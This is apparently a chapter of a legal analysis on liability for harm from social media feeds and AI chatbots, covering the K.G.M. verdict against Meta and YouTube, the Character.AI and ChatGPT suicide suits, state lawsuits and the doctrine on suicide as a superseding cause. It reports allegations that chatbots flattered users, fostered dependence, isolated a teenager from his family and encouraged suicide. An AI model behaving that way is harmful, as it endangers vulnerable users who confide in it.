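The company owes Martin compensation only if he proves his claim against it. Ruth's poverty gives him a reason to sue the company, but it doesn't show that the company did wrong. If the managers had no warning that their design could make users violent, and had taken reasonable care to find out, it would be hard to justify holding them liable for the attack on the basis of fault. One could still argue for strict liability, on the grounds that the company profits from all its users and can spread the cost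 of the rare attack among them, while Martin can't spread it.

Victims may want things that dividing fault doesn't provide. A woman who says ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her sued OpenAI in April 2026 because she feared he would attack her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his conversations. She did not have to wait for an injury or prove what had caused his state of mind. Such an order could have helped Martin, but only if someone had told him Ruth was spending her evenings discussing him.

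Martin may also want to know how it happened. OpenAI tried to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations out of public view, citing privacy, the police investigation and a federal law on electronic communications. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a judge in California ordered their release with limited redactions in December 2026. Ruth's privacy counts for more than Van Rootselaar's because she is alive, and much of what she confided over two years has nothing to do with Martin. A judge could let his lawyers read the passages about him, along with the company's records of how it designed the replies, and keep the rest private.

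## K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube: a jury divides liability for feeds

Martin never opened the companion app, so nobody can argue that he accepted the risk. In most lawsuits over feeds, the injured person is the user, and the company can argue that the user chose to keep scrolling. The first user to win a jury verdict against social media companies was a young woman from Chico, California, known in court papers as K.G.M.

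K.G.M. sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap in 2023. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reports that she blamed them for thoughts of self-harm and for body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. She was 20 when the trial ended. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction*, report that she told the jury she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and had been on social media "all day long" as a child.

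The choice at issue in K.G.M.'s lawsuit is her daily decision to open the apps again, which is less dramatic than Ruth's gift or Ruth's attack on Martin. K.G.M.'s lawyers treated that decision as a result of what the companies had done to her, while a sceptic would treat it as her own contribution to her injuries. She was hardly responsible for starting at six, but she was a teenager for much of the time that followed.

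### Negligent design without a defective product

Hundreds of similar California cases came before one judge, Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court. The plaintiffs filed a joint 300-page complaint with 13 legal claims. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Kuhl decided which claims could go ahead, assuming all the allegations were true.

The complaint alleged that the apps build each young user's feed from data they collect about that user, and that they hold back rewards such as likes and release them at unpredictable moments. People form stronger habits when rewards are unpredictable, as on a slot machine. The plaintiffs argued that teenagers are especially susceptible because they already compare themselves with others. They said the companies could have offered alternatives, including effective parental controls and default limits on how long and how often children use the apps. Those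 alternatives described a better-designed feed to compare with the real one.

Kuhl ruled in October 2023 that the platforms were not "products", which ended the strict liability claims, under which the plaintiffs would not have had to prove carelessness. She allowed them to sue for negligence, and to sue Meta for fraudulently concealing what it knew. By the time of her trial, K.G.M. was claiming that the companies had been negligent and had negligently failed to warn her.

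The ruling makes a company's knowledge more important. To win a negligence claim, Ruth would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, so she would need the managers' figures on heavy users.

### Harm from design and harm from content

Because Section 230 protects platforms from liability for other people's posts, Kuhl distinguished harm caused by a platform's own features from harm caused by the posts. If a girl develops an eating disorder because posts recommend starvation diets, the harm comes from content, but if she becomes ill because she loses sleep to endless scrolling and a filter keeps showing her a thinner face, it comes from design. Kuhl noted in 2023 that the plaintiffs' allegations about eating disorders pointed to both.

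The companies later asked Judge Kuhl for *summary judgment*, which would have rejected K.G.M.'s claims without a trial. A judge grants it only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side, and Kuhl refused in November 2025. Meta argued that infinite scroll, the feature that keeps loading new posts, had merely led K.G.M. to content, and that the content caused any harm. Kuhl answered in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025) that a company can be liable for a feature that drives someone to keep watching, even if the content is also harmful. The company does not gain immunity just because the injury would not have happened without other people's posts.

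Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise That* (2026) objects that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions as design defects, which removed most of Section 230's protection without repealing it. The objection has some merit. Children would not stay up scrolling through posts that bored them, so infinite scroll does harm only in combination with posts that people want to see.

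If a man dies only because two bullets hit him, both shooters caused his death, and a law that protected one would not have to protect the other. Kuhl's distinction between the posts and the scrolling makes sense in principle, but it is much harder to apply, because jurors have to judge what the scrolling did to a girl who never experienced it without the posts. The best evidence would come from an experiment that gave similar children the same posts with and without infinite scroll. The experiments on feeds described earlier mostly changed which posts people saw.

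Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge handling the parallel federal cases in Oakland, reached a different result on the same feature. She ruled in November 2023 that Section 230 protects endless feeds and algorithms that promote engagement, though a company might still have to warn users about them. A plaintiff who blames infinite scroll may therefore have a stronger claim in California state court than in federal court there.

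The ranking algorithm is the hardest feature to classify, because choosing the order of posts is both a design decision and an editorial one. Meta asked Kuhl to rule that Section 230 covered harm from recommended content. She declined because California procedure let her decide only issues that would dispose of a whole claim. At the trial, according to Huamani and Ortutay, K.G.M.'s lawyers pointed to infinite feeds, notifications and autoplay. These features keep a person on the app, whereas ranking determines what she sees there, so it is more likely to change her opinions. The verdict would therefore be of little help to someone who complained that a feed had changed her politics.

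### Free speech

The companies also relied on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, including damages awarded by courts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts as expression. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s claims would force it to arrange posts differently. Kuhl replied that infinite scroll affects how people use a platform whatever the posts are about, so it is unlike an editor's choice of articles. The Supreme Court had left open whether its reasoning covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

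Snap cited a more recent decision by a federal appeal court about a California law to stop platforms from showing children how many likes a post had received. The court held that this part of the law regulated the content of speech and failed the strict test for such rules. Kuhl thought the decision did not help Snap, because the plaintiffs complained about notifications that manipulated how much time they spent on the app. The difference is small, since a notification that a friend liked a photograph also conveys a message. Still, a company could send the same message once a day instead of when it is most likely to bring a teenager back.

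### How Instagram interacted with her over time

K.G.M. had testified that she used Instagram rather than Facebook because she liked what she saw there. Meta treated this as evidence that content had drawn her in. Kuhl accepted that K.G.M.'s reason for starting to use Instagram might be relevant to the cause of her injuries, but also found evidence that "the manner in which Instagram interacted with K.G.M. over time" had contributed to them, through features that affected whether she kept using it.

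Kuhl's remark resembles the Court of Appeal's approach in *Allcard v Skinner*, which gave more weight to Miss Allcard's condition when she made her gifts than to her earlier choice to join the sisterhood. Under Kuhl's reasoning, a company can't use a child's first reason for opening an app to explain all the years of use that followed. But the remark concerns causation, not whether K.G.M. was free to stop, and Kuhl left the jury to decide whether the evidence was convincing.

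### Whether the feeds caused her illness

Lawyers distinguish *general causation*, whether something can cause a type of harm, from *specific causation*, whether it did so in the plaintiff's case. Dr Bagot, K.G.M.'s main expert on general causation, concluded that features of the platforms could cause the kind of mental harm K.G.M. claimed. On Snapchat, for example, Bagot pointed to unpredictable rewards, disappearing messages, infinite scroll and filters that alter a person's appearance. The companies tried to exclude this testimony, but Kuhl admitted it.

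The evidence of specific causation included K.G.M.'s own statements that autoplay had contributed to her addiction, that TikTok's endless scrolling had interfered with her sleep, and that social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression. Kuhl reasoned that a jury could conclude that Snapchat's features had harmed K.G.M., since she had used it and an expert thought its features could cause such harm. This was enough to justify a trial, but it would be weak proof on its own. Millions of teenagers used Snapchat without becoming ill, and people are not always right about what made them depressed.

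Statistics might not have settled the question either. Suppose 10 in every 100 girls like K.G.M. would become depressed without heavy use of feeds, and 16 would with it. Heavy use then accounts for six of the 16 cases, less than half. But K.G.M. claimed that the feeds had worsened her illness, not that she would otherwise have been healthy. Heavy use might deepen the depression of all 16 girls, including the 10 who would have been depressed anyway, and a count of cases would not show this.

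The companies' best factual argument was that she had many other reasons to be unwell. Meta pointed to a turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. That helps Meta somewhat, but how much depends on whether the therapists asked her about social media. According to YouTube's data, she averaged about one minute a day on Shorts, its feed of brief videos with infinite scroll, which would come to about 30 hours over five years. This is a strong answer to the complaint about infinite scroll, but not to the one about autoplay on YouTube's longer videos.

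The companies and some researchers also dispute whether anyone can be addicted to social media. Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists social media addiction as a separate disorder. Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told* reports that in a later trial in Tennessee, a Meta safety executive admitted she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but said she had seen no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use". A child who loses sleep every night is harmed whatever a doctor calls it, but the label affects how much responsibility K.G.M. herself bears. The companies could more plausibly argue that she should have stopped if she merely had a bad habit than if she had an addiction, which would have made stopping very hard.

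### The seven verdict questions

The trial lasted about five weeks, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified. TikTok and Snap had settled before it began, leaving Meta and YouTube. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, according to Fortune (2026). On 25 March 2026 they returned two forms, the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). Both contained the same seven questions, which in simpler words were:

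1. Was the company negligent in designing or operating its platform?
2. Was this negligence a substantial factor in causing K.G.M. harm?
3. Did the company know, or should it have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous to a minor who used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise this?
5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable company in its position have warned users or told them how to use the platform safely?
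7. Was the lack of an adequate warning a substantial factor in causing K.G.M. harm?

The jury answered yes to all seven questions for both companies. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim. The vote was 10 to 2 each time, with the same two jurors dissenting.

The first two questions cover ordinary negligence, and a company was liable if the jury answered yes to both. The other five cover failure to warn, and that claim would have failed if the jury had answered no to any of them. Question 3 is about minors, so the verdict is weaker support for a claim by an adult such as Ruth. Her lawyer would have to show that the company should have recognised a danger to adults, perhaps to isolated adults in particular.

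Question 4 comes closest to the issue of what a user could be expected to decide for herself. A company did not need to warn users about an obvious danger. Ruth could use the managers' figures here, since she had no way of knowing how the app affected other heavy users.

To answer Question 7, the jurors had to judge what a warning would have changed. The companies pointed out that K.G.M. had not read the terms of service. Her expert replied that a useful warning would have to be large and prominent. Meta did not dispute that K.G.M. and her mother had never seen a warning about Instagram's safety. Her mother learned of the dangers from the television programme *60 Minutes*, long after K.G.M. had started using social media. She testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier.

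A parent in her position has good reason to believe that, whether or not it is true. The US surgeon general called for warning labels on social media in 2024, and a company could point to parents who heard about this and gave their children phones anyway. But the jury had to consider only what this family would have done, so a warning can be a substantial factor even if most families would ignore it.

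### Her family, her earlier illness and her own choices

The jury assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube, leaving none for K.G.M., her mother, TikTok or Snap. This does not mean the jurors thought all four were blameless. Jurors divide fault only among the people and companies they are asked to consider, and none of the seven questions was about K.G.M.'s share of the fault or her mother's.

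Huamani and Ortutay report that the jurors had to ignore the content of the posts and videos. K.G.M. had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, so the jurors could find both companies liable even if they believed her home life had also harmed her.

The law treats earlier illness similarly. Before the trial, ByteDance, TikTok's owner, argued that it could not be liable because K.G.M. already had mental health problems when she began using TikTok. Kuhl answered that a jury should decide whether TikTok had added to those problems. Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant who worsens a plaintiff's existing condition pays only for the worsening. The defendant must also compensate a fragile person in full, even if a healthier person would not have been harmed.

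California uses comparative fault, so a jury can assign part of the fault to the user's own choices, but a child has to be only as careful as a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience. Under that standard, a six-year-old opening YouTube needs to take very little care, and a 16-year-old who ignores a clear warning is held to somewhat more. Ruth would get no allowance for age, and she ignored a friend's warning, so a jury would probably assign her a share of the fault.

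Fault assigned to K.G.M. would have reduced the damages more than the same share assigned to her mother. Suppose $1 million of the $3 million in compensation had been for medical bills and other financial losses and $2 million for suffering. If the jury had assigned K.G.M. 20 percent of the fault, she would have received 80 percent of the full amount, or $2.4 million. If it had assigned that 20 percent to her mother instead, the companies would still have owed all of the financial losses but only 80 percent of the damages for suffering, for a total of $2.6 million.

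Meta could still describe K.G.M.'s home life as a cause of her illness without accusing anyone in her family of fault. That may have been wiser, since jurors might have reacted badly to a company that blamed a mother who had never received a warning. It also means that the 70/30 split, which compares only the two companies, is a poor guide to how much the jurors thought her family or anything else contributed.

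### Compensation and punishment

The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed it to add $3 million in punitive damages, with $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube. Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026) puts the totals at $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for YouTube's owner, Google.

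Under California law, malice includes despicable conduct by someone who consciously disregards other people's safety, even if they don't wish to hurt anyone. That definition suits accusations about feeds, because a company can want children to stay online and not care what that does to them. Klenk criticizes much the same attitude when he describes manipulation as a kind of carelessness. The plaintiff has to prove malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for negligence.

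Punitive damages are also the part of the award most like moral blame, because a jury can punish one company more without punishing the other less. Compensation cannot exceed the loss, so a larger share for YouTube means a smaller one for Meta. This jury nevertheless used the same 70/30 ratio for both kinds of damages.

The punishment was small for companies of this size. Reuters notes that each has annual capital spending of over $100 billion, and at that rate Meta spends $4.2 million in less than half an hour. The threat came from the number of other plaintiffs. If 3,000 of them each won $6 million, the total would be $18 billion.

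### The appeals

Kuhl rejected Meta and Google's request to set the verdict aside or order a new trial on 9 June 2026, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and repeated its view that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and cannot be linked to a single app. YouTube appealed on 13 July. One of its core arguments at trial was that it is a video service and not social media, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

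YouTube's objection to the label is weak because the verdict questions were about the platform's design and operation, and a video service can be negligent in those too. The argument about many causes is more useful before a jury than on appeal, since appeal judges usually accept a jury's view of the facts if reasonable evidence supports it, but decide legal questions for themselves. The companies' best chance is therefore to argue that Kuhl misread Section 230 or the First Amendment, and that the jury heard too much about content. Both companies repeatedly objected during the trial that the evidence was straying into content. If they win on that ground, K.G.M. could lose her damages even though no court had found that the feeds didn't harm her.

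### Lawsuits by states and schools

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating state consumer protection law. MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that Meta misrepresented how safe Instagram and Facebook were and exposed young users to sexual exploitation and mental harm. The jury took one day to decide, compared with nine in Los Angeles.

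The state's case was simpler in one respect. New Mexico did not have to show how one girl's illness had developed or what part her family had played in it, because the law penalises a company's conduct toward the public. The state allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, so 75,000 violations at the maximum come to $375 million. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M to address kids'* (2026). Paying for treatment is a form of forward-looking responsibility, and it can help teenagers who could never prove that Instagram made them ill.

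Tennessee's attorney general opened a jury trial against Meta on 27 July, arguing that Meta's own research had revealed harm to teenagers but that the public "warning never came" (Law360, *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*). In August, Tennessee obtained a settlement that included new safety rules (Hall, 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media*).

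A coalition of state attorneys general brought a larger case, which went to trial on 18 August (Mekelburg, *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins*, 2026). Meta settled the claims of 47 states on 26 August, ending the trial. It agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen*, 2026). The payment averages about $360 million per state. The safety measures could matter more than the money because they apply to children who have not been harmed yet, whereas K.G.M.'s damages go only to her.

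About 1,200 school districts have also sued to recover what they spend on pupils' mental health, and the federal court chose Breathitt County in rural Kentucky for the first trial. Meta settled with the district on 21 May, less than four weeks before the trial date, and the other companies had settled earlier. Insurance Journal's *Meta Settles First Case Over School Costs Tied to Youth Mental Health* (2026) reports the agreement, which covers only that district.

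### Later cases by individual users

The companies have also had some success. In July 2026 a Florida teenager dropped his addiction lawsuit against Meta a few days before the trial. YouTube, TikTok and Snap had already settled with him, leaving Meta as the only defendant (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). The withdrawal let Meta avoid a verdict but did not establish that its design was safe. The companies' most important legal victory is still Kuhl's 2023 ruling on strict liability, because it requires plaintiffs like K.G.M. to prove negligence.

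Jury selection for the next Los Angeles trial started on 28 October. The plaintiffs were K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, and S.J., a 16-year-old girl. *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reports that Meta settled with K.D.B. during jury selection. On 2 November Snap settled with both plaintiffs, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that this ended the trial.

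Settlements like these show that the companies preferred paying to risking a verdict, but we can't infer from them how strong the evidence was. A company facing thousands of claims may pay to avoid a precedent even in a case it expects to win. The settlements also left the division of responsibility undecided. A jury in the second Los Angeles case might have had to decide how much a 16-year-old can be expected to resist an app, or what her parents should have noticed.

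## The Character.AI and ChatGPT cases: users who died by suicide

Meta and YouTube could point out at K.G.M.'s trial that other people made the videos she watched. A chatbot company can't use this argument, because its own system writes every reply. Since October 2024, relatives of users who died by suicide have sued Character Technologies and OpenAI. Their suits raise the same question as Ruth's self-harm, and the companies can answer, as her companion company would, that the user did it. Most of what the public knows about these users comes from complaints that no jury has tested.

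### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida schoolboy, was 14 when he installed Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and he mostly chose ones based on the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*. After his death, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out her allegations, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage of the case.

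According to Garcia, the conversations became romantic and sexual, and one character asked Sewell to ignore other women's interest in him. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a single day without the character and felt he had fallen in love. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, left the school basketball team and did worse in class. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the character what it would say if he came home right away. It encouraged him to come, and he took his own life moments later.

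His mother's case depends much more on the whole relationship than on the final message. Someone who read only that last exchange might take it for a line from a love story, but it came after ten months in which, by her account, the character had become the centre of his life.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company mainly argued that Garcia was complaining about speech, like the plaintiffs in failed suits over music, films and video games, and that product liability did not apply because the app was a service. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead.

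Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive information, but found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. At that stage she was "not prepared" to hold that they are, and she left the question open. Law professor Eric Goldman answers in a post on his blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that stringing words together is what speech means, and that the real question is whose speech it is. He is right about the definition, but courts sometimes impose liability for speech, such as fraud.

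On product liability, she held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning alone would cover any conversation on an app, since every such conversation depends on the app's design. The ruling is more convincing about features that a judge can describe without quoting a conversation, such as the lack of age checks. Goldman rejects the distinction between design and content here, as he does in the feed cases.

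Conway also let the claims against Google proceed, which matters to any firm that supplies a model to an AI companion company. Garcia alleges that the founders built the underlying technology while working at Google, and that in 2021 Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. Employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into the text. The founders left and started Character Technologies. Google later provided the company with tailored computing services, then in 2024 made a $2.7 billion licensing deal with it and rehired the founders. Conway held that if these allegations were true, Google could be liable as a component maker and for knowingly assisting the company's wrongdoing.

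Goldman fears that under this reasoning, anyone who supplies a language model could be strictly liable for whatever others build with it. The ruling is narrower, because it relied on allegations that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. A supplier that sold model access on standard terms to the company behind Ruth's companion would have a better defence.

Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, but did not publish the terms. No appeals court had reviewed Conway's ruling, so other judges may follow it but do not have to.

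### Raine v. OpenAI

According to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT became his suicide coach and systematically isolated him from the people who loved him. In their complaint, they also allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued.

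OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it.

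This history helps OpenAI argue that ChatGPT didn't cause the death, because someone with long-standing suicidal thoughts might have died without ever using a chatbot. But the company knows about the history only because he typed it into ChatGPT, which makes it harder to argue that the death was unforeseeable. The figures on help and on flagged messages could both be accurate, in which case a jury would have to decide whether ChatGPT's repeated advice to seek help makes up for what else it wrote.

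OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the product. Its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safety measures. Under product liability law, however, a manufacturer has to allow for misuse it can reasonably foresee. A company that offers a free study aid can foresee that 16-year-olds will use it without asking their parents. The defence is stronger against an adult who deliberately bypassed a safeguard, although a plaintiff could still argue that it was too easy to bypass.

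### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

Other families sued in November 2025, and their lawyers asked for one San Francisco judge to handle the cases together. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request on 3 February for twelve suits, now called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. The order paused the cases, including OpenAI's challenges to the complaints, until a new judge took over.

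In a supporting memorandum, the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that ChatGPT changed people over time. They say it stored intimate details in a persistent memory, imitated human empathy, mirrored and affirmed users' emotions, prompted them to keep talking and was available at every hour, so that it could replace other relationships. Apart from the imitation of empathy, researchers can measure most of these features. Jain and Park found that stored profiles make models more agreeable, which supports part of this account but not the further claim that agreement made anyone suicidal.

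Five of the first eight suits concern deaths, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the dead as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The parents of Zane Shamblin, the 23-year-old, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to the GPT-4o model, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Ayanian reports the allegation that when Shamblin indicated one morning that it was time to end his life, the chatbot replied with an approving farewell.

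By December 2026 the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports his family's allegation that he started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork and questions about faith. After he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot allegedly took on the role of a philosophical mentor and raised existential ideas that he hadn't asked about. The family also alleges that when he later wrote about suicide, it continued the conversation and romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the exchanges led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

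Of the allegations in these suits, this one is the closest to a claim that a system changed a person's values rather than worsened an illness. It is also among the hardest to prove. Teenagers have long found bleak philosophy in books, and it is difficult to tell whether a chatbot's repetition led a boy to adopt an idea or the chatbot kept repeating it because he responded.

The case is now before Judge Ethan Schulman, and the parties still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product, as the plaintiffs say, or a service, as OpenAI says. Even if it is a service, the families lose strict liability but can still try to prove negligence, which is how K.G.M. won.

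Some plaintiffs also rely on criminal law. Three suits from October 2026 include claims of manslaughter and of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide (Gibson, 2026, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*). In a civil case, breaking a safety statute can count as proof of negligence. But California's statute on suicide covers only people who deliberately aid or encourage it, and a family would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a user to die.

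### The states' suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers. With Florida's suit from June, nine state courts will consider similar claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling harmful products safe, including in statements addressed to parents. The states say that the models encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, and that their flattery and imitation of emotion manipulate users and make them dependent. They also say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

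A state that sues over misleading statements may not have to prove why any particular user died, so Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts would not be a defence. New Mexico had the same advantage against Meta. But a penalty for misleading the public does not determine how responsibility for one death should be divided.

### Why courts treated suicide as a superseding cause

For most of the last two centuries, the families would probably have lost at the start, because courts generally treated suicide as a superseding cause, which relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. In 1881, for example, the US Supreme Court heard the case of a railway passenger who was injured in a collision and took his own life eight months later while mentally ill. The Court held that the legal cause of his death was his own act, not the railway's carelessness.

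One reason was that English common law classed suicide as a crime. Judges also saw it as a free and deliberate choice, the kind of act that Hart and Honoré thought breaks a causal link. They worried, too, about where liability would end. A careless driver, an unfaithful husband and a harsh teacher may all add to someone's despair, and few people would want a court to hold each of them liable for a death.

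Courts then made exceptions. A hospital or jail that has a suicidal person in its care must take reasonable steps to protect him, and it can't use his suicide as a defence, because the duty exists to prevent it. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court recognised two more exceptions. A careless defendant is liable if he caused a mental condition that left the person unable to control a suicidal impulse. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress is liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the person could still control himself.

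Neither exception in *Tate* fits a gradual change. Suppose Ruth harmed herself calmly, because two years of sympathetic agreement had persuaded her that her life was not worth much. She felt no uncontrollable impulse, and the company never meant to distress her. The more a system changed someone's view of her life, the less her act would look like the loss of control the rule requires. Patty Hearst's lawyers had the same difficulty when they argued duress.

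Foreseeability is a better test. If a design was careless because it created a risk that some users would harm themselves, it makes little sense to excuse the company because a user did so. Conway moved toward this test when she held that, on Garcia's allegations, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app. Still, the test would not make a man liable for ending a relationship, even if he knew his partner was fragile, because ending it isn't careless.

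Even if the suicide does not end the claim, a jury might assign some fault to the person who died. Suppose parents prove a loss of $2 million and the jury assigns their adult son 40 percent of the fault. Under ordinary comparative fault, they would receive $1.2 million. But in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's highest court refused to count a suicidal patient's self-injury against her, because her carers had a duty to prevent it. If a judge took the same view of a chatbot company, the parents would receive the full $2 million. A court is more likely to take this view if the company knew about the user's state.

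### Nally and the pastors' duty

OpenAI's best California precedent on duty of care may be *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, 24, belonged to a large Protestant church in Los Angeles and received counselling from its pastors. In March 1979 he attempted suicide, and in hospital he told two pastors that he was sorry he had survived, which they did not tell his doctors. He died by suicide less than three weeks later, and his parents sued the church and the pastors.

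The Supreme Court of California held that counsellors who are not professional therapists have no legal duty to prevent a suicide or to refer a suicidal person to a professional. Courts had previously imposed such duties on hospitals, which controlled the patient's surroundings. The pastors had no such control, and several doctors had also seen Nally. The court feared that liability would discourage churches and volunteers from helping people in despair. His parents also accused the pastors of making his condition worse, but the court found too little admissible evidence of that.

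Two of the seven justices agreed with the result for a different reason. They thought pastors who presented themselves as able to counsel suicidal people did owe a limited duty to urge those people to see a doctor, and that these pastors had met it. OpenAI could use this opinion too, since the company says ChatGPT told Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

But *Nally* mainly protects people who fail to rescue someone. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide and drew him away from his family. A pastor who encouraged suicide could not defend himself by showing that he had earlier recommended a doctor. If the Raines can prove only that ChatGPT should have done more, *Nally* is a serious obstacle.

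### Counsellor, publisher or product maker

The policy behind *Nally* only partly fits a chatbot company. OpenAI is not a volunteer whom the threat of liability would drive out of charitable work, and it can insure itself and raise its prices. But that threat might lead it to make ChatGPT refuse to discuss suicide at all, which could leave some users with nobody to talk to at night.

The companies prefer to compare themselves to publishers. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by FIRE, a free-speech group that considers Conway's analysis cursory. In a leading example, *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents blamed Ozzy Osbourne's recorded songs for their 19-year-old son's suicide. A California appeal court rejected the claim, partly because nobody had urged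 particular listeners to act in real time, as the radio station had in *Weirum*. A chatbot does respond to a particular person in real time, so part of the court's reasoning favours the families.

Human speakers can also be liable for what they say to one person. In 2019 Massachusetts' highest court upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. At 17 she had pressed her boyfriend to end his life and told him to go through with it when he hesitated. The court held that free speech rights did not protect her. However, Carter wanted her boyfriend to end his life, and nobody alleges that anyone at OpenAI wanted that of a user.

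Comparing the company to a product maker lets a court examine decisions the company made for all users, such as whether the system claims to be human or remembers what users confide in it. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* lists manufacturing faults, defective design and missing warnings as the usual grounds for a claim, and the families rely mainly on design and warnings. The comparison leaves out what the company knows about the individual user.

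| | Responds to one person | Can learn what that person has said | Can change what users get later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastor in *Nally* | Yes | Yes | Only his own advice |
| Record company | No | No | Only in new releases |
| Maker of a kitchen appliance | No | No | By redesign or recall |
| Chatbot company | Yes, through its system | Yes, from stored conversations | Yes, for everyone at once |

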